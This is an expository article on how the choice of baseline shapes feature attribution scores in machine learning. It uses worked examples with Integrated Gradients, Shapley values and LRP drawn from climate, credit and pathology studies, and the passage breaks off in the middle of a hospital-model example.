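# Choosing a baseline for feature attribution: in-distribution and physically meaningful reference inputs, and what the resulting scores mean

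## What a baseline is and what an attribution relative to it measures

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features, and returns a number, such as a forecast temperature, the score of the class "killer whale" or the estimated risk of a disease. A feature can be a pixel, a blood measurement, the temperature in one cell of a map, or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

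People use these scores to check models whose inner workings they can't read directly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found that the scores for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. They also used the scores to find a spurious rule in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, where the word "charles" pushed the network towards the class of yes/no questions.

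A feature attribution score credits a feature, such as a pixel, with part of the difference between a model's outputs for two inputs. One is the explained input, $x$, whose output needs explaining. The other is the baseline, $x'$ (also called the reference), in which the feature may have a different value. Much of the debate about choosing a baseline concerns whether it should be in-distribution, meaning of a kind that the process behind the training data could plausibly produce, and whether it should be physically meaningful, meaning that it describes a possible or well-defined state of the system that the model represents. Whether these are good requirements depends on how the baseline affects the scores, and a linear model is enough to show that effect.

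### The linear model

Take a weighted sum with no constant term, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The obvious attribution is that feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that this is correct only for a baseline of zero. In general

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i),$$

so feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and $w_i x_i$ is the special case $x' = 0$. Anyone who multiplies coefficients by feature values to debug a linear model has therefore already picked a baseline. With the average input as baseline, the same model gives large contributions where the input departs from the average and none where it doesn't. The need for a baseline comes from the task of attribution itself, and a simpler model does not remove it.

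*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a numerical example. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. For an investor who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars. Relative to a baseline of zero, the first investment contributed 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000.

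If we instead compare the same investor with someone who put 95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the baseline yields 99,750 and the difference to explain is 15,250. The first investment accounts for 5,250 of this difference and the second for 10,000, which reverses their order of importance.

The choice of baseline also changes the scores in trained networks. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ varies around 2. A typical value of $X_2$ should get a score of about 2 against a zero baseline and about 0 against a baseline of feature means. Researchers have often found that attribution methods disagree about which features matter. Koenen and Wright argue that this is mainly because the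 methods measure effects differently, in large part due to their baselines, and less because some methods are better than others.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value

A neural network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each of these is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay put. In a linear model the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, but in a network it varies from input to input, so one has to decide where to take it. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes it at every point on the straight line from baseline to explained input:

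$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. For a linear model, the formula again gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. To see why, write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the line. The first line below is the chain rule and the second is the fundamental theorem of calculus:

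$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x').$$

In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend using more points if the scores don't add up. Comparing the totals is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't help with choosing a baseline because completeness holds for every baseline.

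The baseline Shapley value reaches the same total by another route. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the features as the players and give every absent feature its baseline value. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $f(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$ be the output for an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $x'$. Then

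$$\phi_i(x, x') = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ f\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}}; x'_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}\big) - f\big(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S}\big) \Big].$$

The formula is easier to follow as a procedure:

- Start from the baseline and put the features in some order.
- Switch them one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and record how far the output jumps when feature $i$ switches.
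- Repeat for every possible order and average the jumps.

In each order, the changes in output add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ because the input starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$. The features' average changes across orders therefore have the same sum. The procedure needs no gradient, so it also works for decision trees. Other versions of the Shapley value fill in absent features using their distribution conditional on the features kept. Both methods have variants that average over many baselines.

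### One input, three baselines

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and let the explained input be $(2, 3)$, so that the output is 6. IG and the baseline Shapley value give the same scores for each of these three baselines:

| Baseline $x'$ | $f(x')$ | $f(x) - f(x')$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

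With the baseline $(0,0)$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ equals the current value of $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line to $(2,3)$ and averages 1.5. Since $x_1$ increases by 2, its IG score is 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ averages 1 and $x_2$ increases by 3, so its IG score is also 3. In the Shapley procedure, the first feature to switch leaves the output at 0 because the other feature is still 0, so the second adds the full 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 3.

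With the baseline $(1,1)$, $x_2$ averages 2 along the line while $x_1$ moves by 1, so $x_1$ scores 2. $x_1$ averages 1.5 while $x_2$ moves by 2, so $x_2$ scores 3. The Shapley jumps for $x_1$ are 1 if it switches first and 3 if it switches second, and those for $x_2$ are 2 and 4. The averages are again 2 and 3.

With $(2,0)$, only $x_2$ differs from the baseline, so it takes everything.

The model, input and output are the same in all three rows, and each row's scores are valid relative to its baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with this function at $(1,1)$, where the baseline $(0,0)$ gives scores of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the baseline $(1,0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. It would be wrong to report that "$x_1$ contributed 3" without stating the baseline, because other baselines give 2 or 0 for the same model and input.

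IG and the Shapley value do not always agree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results over the other. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with the same baseline, the output is 216. IG divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Both methods divide the same total, but changing the baseline can change that total.

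### Features that equal their baseline value

In the last row of the table, $x_1$ gets a score of zero, although the model multiplies by it, because its input and baseline values are both 2. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG is therefore zero, and replacing 2 with 2 in the Shapley procedure doesn't change the output.

The effect is easy to see on images. A black image is a popular baseline because it appears to contain no evidence for any answer. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied IG with a black baseline to a network that had correctly recognised a killer whale. The black parts of the whale could not receive any credit, however much the network relied on them. A baseline of any other constant colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. With a black baseline, dark grey pixels also get smaller scores, because they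 are close to black and the factor in front of the integral is therefore small.

Sturmfels and colleagues also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. If a model correctly rates the patient as high risk and an analyst runs IG with an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets a score of zero.

This behaviour is intended. If the baseline stands for missing features, a feature that matches it counts as missing and should get no credit. Sarpong and Commey list this property among the standard axioms under the name "missingness". But both methods also give zero to any feature the model ignores, so a zero on a heatmap can mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the explained input and the baseline have the same value there. To tell which, one has to look up the baseline value or repeat the attribution with a baseline that differs at that feature.

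### Sensitivity and attribution

A plain gradient needs no baseline, but it measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. In the investment model the gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar would return more in the second investment. The gradient would be the same for an investor with nothing in the second investment, and it does not divide up the 115,000. Ancona and colleagues call measuring this response "local" attribution and dividing up the output "global" attribution; "sensitivity" is a clearer name for the first.

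An attribution has the units of the output, so its scores can add up to a difference between two outputs, whereas a gradient has units of output per unit of feature. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the gradient is $(3, 2)$. If $x_1$ is a length and $x_2$ a speed, the 3 is a speed and the 2 is a length, so their sum has no meaning. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) similarly notes that a gradient describes how the function varies but does not fully explain why a particular input got its prediction.

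A feature can have zero gradient at the input and still account for the whole change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x' = 0$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second, so IG multiplies the average of one half by the distance of 2 and returns the full difference of 1. Real networks also flatten out. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of their image network along the line from the black image, and it rose early and then barely changed.

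Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared sensitivity and attribution in a small case. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable system that meteorologists use as a test bed, and applied seven explanation methods to the network at 500 points. The plain gradient was almost uncorrelated with the methods that multiply a gradient by the input or work in a similar way, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations rose to at most 0.35. The network's forecasts were almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.9999$), so a poor model cannot explain the low correlations.

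### Baselines fixed by the method

Some attribution methods have no baseline in their formula. The simplest is Gradient×Input, which scores feature $i$ as $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, with the gradient taken at the explained input. Its baseline comes into view in a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as approximating the change in output if the input is set to zero. The baseline is therefore zero, and the gradient at the input is used in place of the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. This approximation can be poor. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, both scores are 6, so they sum to 12, twice the output.

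Gradient×Input satisfies completeness exactly in one important case, a ReLU network without biases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs, and a bias is a constant added to that sum. Without biases, doubling the network's input doubles its output, and the gradient is the same all the way from zero to $x$. Gradient×Input then equals IG with a zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey overlook this case when they write that Gradient×Input satisfies completeness only for linear models. Most real networks do have biases, and their Gradient×Input scores generally don't sum to the change in output.

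An implicit baseline can also change unnoticed when the input's units change. Suppose a model returns twice the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 10 °C, the output and the Gradient×Input score are both 20. If we rewrite the model to accept Fahrenheit and give it the same temperature, 50 °F, the output is still 20, but the gradient is 2/1.8 and the score is 55.6, because the comparison is now with 0 °F instead of 0 °C. IG and the baseline Shapley value give the same score in either unit as long as the user converts the baseline along with the input, a property Sundararajan and Najmi call affine scale invariance.

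Preprocessing has the same effect as a change of units and is much more common. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz-63 system, in its raw coordinates, never visits the all-zero state. Subtracting the mean from each variable, as is routine before training, makes zero the mean state. The Gradient×Input formula stays the same, but its scores now describe departures from the mean.

The baseline is harder to see in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, using a propagation rule to divide the credit that reaches each neuron among that neuron's inputs. The first rules were heuristic. Montavon and colleagues later showed how to derive such rules from a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron, around a "root point" where the quantity to be divided is zero. The root point is that neuron's baseline, and each rule corresponds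 to a different way of choosing it.

Consider a neuron that returns $\max(0,\, 2a_1 - a_2)$ and receives $a = (2, 1)$, so that it returns 3. Each input contributes its weight times its distance from the root point:

- The basic rule puts the root point at $(0, 0)$. The inputs contribute 4 and −1.
- A second rule takes the nearest root point along the direction of the gradient, which is $(0.8, 1.6)$. The contributions are 2.4 and 0.6.
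- A third rule lets only positive contributions through. It amounts to lowering $a_1$ until the neuron returns zero and leaving $a_2$ alone. The root point is $(0.5, 1)$, and the contributions are 3 and 0.

All three add up to 3, but the second input gets a negative score under the first rule, a positive score under the second, and zero under the third. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2016) identified the root points of the first two rules this way in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*.

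The choice of LRP rule also affects the scores for a whole network. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic rule, with a stabilising term that they treat as negligible, gives the same scores as Gradient×Input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn that standard LRP gives any zero input a zero score, whether or not the user wanted a comparison with zero. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Gradient×Input correlated at 0.95 with two LRP variants close to the basic rule, but only at 0.68 with a variant that passes only positive contributions at one layer.

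Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, doubt that root points provide much of a foundation for LRP. They proved that if the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to a form of Gradient×Input. If the root points may vary with the input, they can be chosen to produce any explanation. The Taylor expansion is also valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. In a small test network, a substantial number of samples had root points outside that region.

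An LRP heatmap is also harder to judge in practice than an IG heatmap. With IG, a reader can look at the baseline and decide whether it is a sensible comparison. The root points of an LRP explanation belong to separate neurons, most of them deep inside the network, and there may be no single image or weather map that produces them all.

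## Stating the question before choosing the baseline

An attribution divides the difference between two outputs among the features, so it can only explain why a model gave one output rather than another. The baseline determines the output used for comparison. Someone who asks only why a model gave a loan applicant a default risk of 28% hasn't said what to compare that risk with, so whoever picks the baseline decides that for them.

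Ordinary explanations have the same form. In a 2019 review of social-science research on explanation, Tim Miller concluded that people explain why an event P happened rather than some event Q that didn't, an idea he credited to the philosopher Peter Lipton (1990). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote the passage in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) draw on related research, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), to argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with outcomes they would consider normal, which serve as Q.

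Changing Q can change the answer even when P stays the same. Merrick and Taly imagine software that gives a student's work a B+. They would compare it with the submissions that got an A−, the next grade up. Comparing it with all submissions would include failing work, which has little to do with why the student missed the higher grade.

### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly turned this idea into a procedure, which they call "formulate, approximate, explain":

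- Formulate a contrastive question, and let it pick out the baselines. For the B+, these are all the submissions that got an A−.
- Approximate the Shapley values of the explained input against baselines drawn from that group, one baseline at a time.
- Explain the result by summarising these scores, usually as a mean with a confidence interval, after checking that the mean doesn't hide anything important.

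Earlier methods with a single baseline mostly used one meant to be neutral, such as a black image. Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose the baselines deliberately.

They tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the lending platform Lending Club will default. The model consists of decision trees and uses five features. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Merrick and Taly explained this output against all applications and then against accepted applications only:

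| Baselines | Average risk | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts get the largest attribution in both rows. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seem irrelevant when the applicant is compared with everyone, but together they make up about a third of the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones. Merrick and Taly prefer the second row because an applicant who asks about a rejection doesn't care how they compare with other rejected people.

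The zeros in the first row can also be averages of effects that cancel. Merrick and Taly grouped the individual comparisons with all applications into five clusters by similarity of scores. The debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.04 against one cluster of baselines, and −0.05 and −0.06 against two others, so its average of zero comes largely from cancellation.

The cancellation is larger in their model of bicycle rentals, which predicted 210 rentals for 9 pm on a day in May. Relative to the average prediction of 151, the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. The hour contributed +140 against a cluster of baselines with an average prediction of 28 rentals, and −247 against a cluster with an average of 375, presumably because 9 pm is busier than the middle of the night and quieter than rush hour.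 The question "Why so many rentals at 9 pm?" can't be usefully answered without specifying which hours to compare it with.

Someone who chooses baselines carelessly can also end up answering a question nobody would ask. In a third case, Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that a well-educated person was unlikely to earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. One existing approach, which draws each baseline value uniformly from its possible range, attributed nearly all of the difference (−0.79) to the person's lack of capital gains. More than 90% of the people in the dataset have no capital gains either, but almost all of the uniformly sampled baselines did.

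### One temperature map and four questions

A climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues shows how much the question can change an attribution when the model and the input stay fixed. Their data came from 80 runs of one climate model from 1850 to 2100, with historical conditions up to 2014 and a high-emissions scenario (SSP3-7.0) afterward. All the runs have the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but each has its own natural fluctuations. Averaging the global temperature over the runs removes most of these fluctuations and leaves the "forced" temperature, the part due to the outside influences.

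Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate a year's forced temperature from a single run's map of average temperatures for that year. This is harder than averaging the map, because the estimate has to exclude natural variability such as El Niño. Each map had 10,512 grid cells. The small network had two hidden layers of eight and five ReLU units. It was trained on 70 runs, and on the other 10 its estimates were off by an average of 0.068 °C.

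They then took the 2022 map from the 80th run, for which the network estimated 15.4 °C, and explained this estimate against four baselines. All but the zero baseline came from the same run.

| Baseline | Output for baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores are strongest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica | Why 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C? |
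| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific | Why warmer than in 1850–1880? |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean | Why cooler than in 2025? |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and northern Pacific | Why cooler than at the end of the century? |

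Mamalakis and colleagues computed the scores with IG and with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a neural network. The two methods gave almost identical maps for every baseline, probably because the network is simple and its task is close to linear. Changing the baseline changed the maps far more than changing the method did. The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is 1850–1880 but unimportant when it is zero, and much of the deep tropics matters only when it is zero.

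Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the zero-baseline map as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe well above 0 °C. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. With a baseline of 0 °C, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG is the temperature of the grid cell, which is highest in the tropics. A model that took a plain average of all the cells would also give the tropics the highest scores.

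The comparisons with actual years show more about what the network learned. The 2025 map has a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so the explained input and the baseline differ a lot there, yet the scores are small. This suggests that the network has learned to ignore this source of natural variability. The high latitudes also get small scores in the comparison with 1850–1880, although they warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide to forced warming.

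### Whether classification needs only one baseline

In the climate experiment, the user had to specify the contrast. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that this is less necessary in classification, because the classes already provide one. For example, labelling a slide "tumour" means choosing that label over "healthy". They conclude that a single baseline should be enough, and that it should be neutral, meaning that it gives every class the same probability, so that the scores depend only on the input being explained.

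Suppose a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for "killer whale" is $2 \times \text{fin} + 3 \times \text{patch}$, where "patch" is the white patch behind the eye, and the logit for "dolphin" is $2 \times \text{fin}$. The picture contains both features, so each equals 1. With a neutral baseline of $(0, 0)$, the killer whale logit of 5 divides into 3 for the patch and 2 for the fin, even though the fin is equally good evidence for a dolphin.

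This is a fair answer to "why killer whale rather than nothing in particular?" but a poor one to "why killer whale rather than dolphin?" Replacing the neutral baseline with a dolphin, $(1, 0)$, gives 0 for the fin and 3 for the patch. Keeping the neutral baseline but explaining the difference between the two logits, which is $3 \times \text{patch}$, gives the same scores.

So a neutral baseline can be used to contrast classes if the user chooses an output that matches the contrast. Someone still has to name the other class, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 candidates. People also care about contrasts that aren't between classes. A doctor might ask why the model finds a tumour in this month's scan when it found none in last month's, and the natural baseline for that question is last month's scan.

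A neutral baseline can also be hard to find. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, needed one for microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that a classifier has to work on thousands of small patches. A pretrained network turns each patch into a feature vector, and the classifier combines these vectors to classify the slide. A vector of zeros may not correspond to any tissue, and it may carry an unintended meaning for the classifier. The dataset average leans towards the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. Vu and colleagues therefore use the opposite class, so for a slide with a tumour they draw the baseline from 30 slides without one.

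They also changed the quantity that the scores divide up. Ordinary IG divides the change in one output, whereas Contrastive Integrated Gradients (CIG) divides the squared distance between the logits of the input and those of the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i(x, x') = \big\| f_{\text{logit}}(x) - f_{\text{logit}}(x') \big\|_2^2 .$$

A positive CIG score means that a feature moved the logits away from those of the baseline, but not necessarily towards "tumour", because the squared distance CIG uses has no direction.

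To judge the attribution scores, Vu and colleagues start with patches from the opposite class, swap in patches from the slide being explained in order of their scores, and record how soon the classifier reaches the right answer. On breast cancer slides with a classifier called CLAM, CIG scored 0.950 on this measure and IG scored 0.891. With a simpler classifier, the two were nearly the same, at 0.965 and 0.962. On one type of lung cancer, CIG raised the CLAM result from 0.396 to 0.603. On another type of lung cancer, a different variant of IG did better than CIG with the simpler classifier.

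These results provide little evidence about whether an opposite-class baseline is a good idea, because IG, CIG and the other variants all used the same one. CIG's gains must come from the squared distance. Vu and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral baseline, and the plain gradient, which has no baseline, did about as well as IG on the breast cancer slides (0.893 with CLAM). Their test would also have favoured an opposite-class baseline, because the test starts from opposite-class patches. A better argument for their choice is that a pathologist is likely to ask what distinguishes a slide from healthy tissue, and an opposite-class baseline fits that question. It suits their kidney slides less well, because these show three subtypes of cancer, so each subtype has two opposites.

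### Reasons for denying credit

Lenders in the United States have had to make a choice of this kind for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the "principal reasons" for the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither the Act nor the regulation defines this term well. The official commentary on Regulation B does suggest two ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, and Barocas and colleagues trace both to a 1985 staff interpretation.

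The current text of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for either of two groups. The first is applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the second is all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

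The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes concern discrimination without intent, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Older guides to denial notices may still be out of date, because the CFPB withdrew two circulars on such notices in May 2025, one of them about complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

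For a traditional scorecard, the two methods are attributions with different baselines. The total score is a sum of points, $\sum_j s_j(x_j)$, so factor $j$ contributes $s_j(x_j) - s_j(r_j)$ relative to another applicant $r$, as in a linear model. Averaging this contribution over a comparison group and reversing its sign gives the shortfall described in the commentary.

The two groups can yield different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 80:

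| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 48 | 18 |
| Level of debt | 20 | 34 | 14 | 23 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 16 | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 17 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 22 | 111 | 31 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's main problem is debt, but compared with everyone, it is payment history, and debt ranks third. If the lender states two reasons, the first comparison gives debt and payment history, while the second gives payment history and length of credit history. This could easily happen in practice. People with poor payment records who barely pass tend to pass because they have little debt, so the group that barely passed has unusually good debt scores.

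Both notices would be acceptable under the commentary, but they answer different questions. The comparison with those who barely passed explains why the lender turned this person down. The comparison with all applicants explains why the person's score is below average, and that average includes others who were turned down. The first comparison seems the better fit for a denial notice.

Machine-learning models make the choice harder because a factor no longer has points of its own. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses baseline Shapley values instead, with baselines drawn from real applicants in a band of passing scores. It groups the features into six blocks, so each baseline takes $2^6 = 64$ evaluations of the model. The paper acknowledges that the Shapley formula does not justify this choice of baselines. It also warns that a block can be too coarse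 for a notice, because a poor result for revolving credit might reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) considers other baselines among the inputs that a model would accept, but doesn't choose one. A common baseline has the best or nearly the best value of every feature, so each applicant is compared with someone close to perfect. A baseline that depends on the applicant can be closer to that applicant, but a lender may find it hard to explain to many customers why their baselines differ.

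### Whether Shapley values suit contrastive questions

Kumar and colleagues accept that people want contrastive explanations but doubt that Shapley values provide good ones. They first object to the usual contrast with the model's average output. There may be no input that produces the average, so it may not be what anyone "expected". If a model returns 0 for half of its inputs and 1 for the rest, nobody who understands it expects 0.5. Merrick and Taly's procedure avoids this problem because the user picks real baselines, but Kumar and colleagues note that it still runs the model on unrealistic mixtures of baseline and input.

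Their deeper objection is that a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch. Each of these effects is a contrast, and people don't find all contrasts equally interesting. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from Lipton, via Miller. A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Even if we know that a long-winged beetle has only the first mutation, Lipton would rather explain its wings by the temperature, because the temperature was necessary, while the second mutation could have replaced the first.

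Let the output be 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be a beetle with neither mutation that lived at another temperature. The wings grow long only once both the temperature and the first mutation have switched, so whichever switches second gets the full 1. Averaging over the orders gives each a Shapley value of one half, even though only the temperature was necessary.

A more specific question removes the difficulty. If we ask why this beetle has long wings when a beetle with the same mutation at another temperature does not, the baseline differs from the input only in temperature, so temperature gets the full score. This helps only when that baseline fits what the person wants to know. If they want a comparison with a beetle that differs in both respects, the scores will still be equal, and telling necessary causes from sufficient ones takes a different kind of analysis.

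Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, develops this reply. The user states which other outcome they have in mind, which features to hold fixed and how the rest may vary, and the method computes Shapley values only against baselines that meet these conditions. In Watson's example, two imaginary patients have identical medical data and a high predicted risk from diabetes, but the first refuses to give up carbohydrates and the second refuses to give up fat. With the first patient's baselines, body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29; with the second's, they score 43 and 67. The model and data are the same for both patients, so the difference comes entirely from the baselines.

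Watson goes further and proposes choosing the baselines that give the user the highest expected reward from acting on the explanation. This criterion is risky. In one of his examples, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't. If the explanation leads the defendant to assign probability $p$ to the tool being biased, the expected reward from suing is $5p - (1 - p) = 6p - 1$, which rises with $p$. The criterion therefore favours whichever baselines make the tool look most biased, whether or not it is. Choosing the baselines to fit the question, before seeing the scores, avoids this.

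Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values are a poor guide to action, and a better baseline helps less with this problem. They consider a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. This person might see a positive score for an above-average feature and try to increase $x$ further, but 2 is the maximum output, so any change to $x$ would lower the output.

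Comparing a person with someone who got the outcome they want does not fully show them what to change, because an attribution score averages over many partial changes and may not equal the effect of any single change they could make. Even in the simple scorecard above, where the score does equal the effect, addressing the main reason for the denial would not be enough for approval. If the applicant raised their debt score to the average of those who barely passed, they would gain 14 points and still be 6 short. Someone who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation, found by searching for a small change to the input that would produce the desired outcome.

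## Taking the baseline from the data

A contrastive question narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't settle it. Someone who asks why a patient's risk score is higher than a healthy person's still has to choose the healthy person's values. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) explained a particle physics classifier that separates signs of new particles from ordinary collisions. They required baselines in this field to come from the data distribution and to be physically intuitive. An analyst can then conclude that, compared with the baseline, certain features make a collision look more like a sign of a new particle.

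A baseline can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A body temperature of 20 °C is possible in a patient with severe hypothermia, but training data from an ordinary ward would contain nothing like it. A reading of 25 °C from a loose thermometer could be in the data without being any patient's temperature. Bardhan and colleagues state both requirements briefly, as constraints specific to their field, but the reason for keeping the baseline in-distribution applies to any model trained on data.

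### The output at the baseline

Attribution scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so their total depends as much on the output at the baseline $x'$ as on the output at the input $x$. Training fits a model's outputs to the training data and constrains them very little where there are no data. There, the output depends on things like the model's architecture and its random starting weights, so two models can agree on every real input and still give very different outputs at an unrealistic baseline.

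Suppose a hospital has two models that score how unwell a patient is from the temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius and the pulse $P$ in beats per minute:

$$f_A = (T - 37) + 0.1\,(P - 70), \qquad f_B = \max(T - 37,\, -2) + 0.1\,(P - 70).$$

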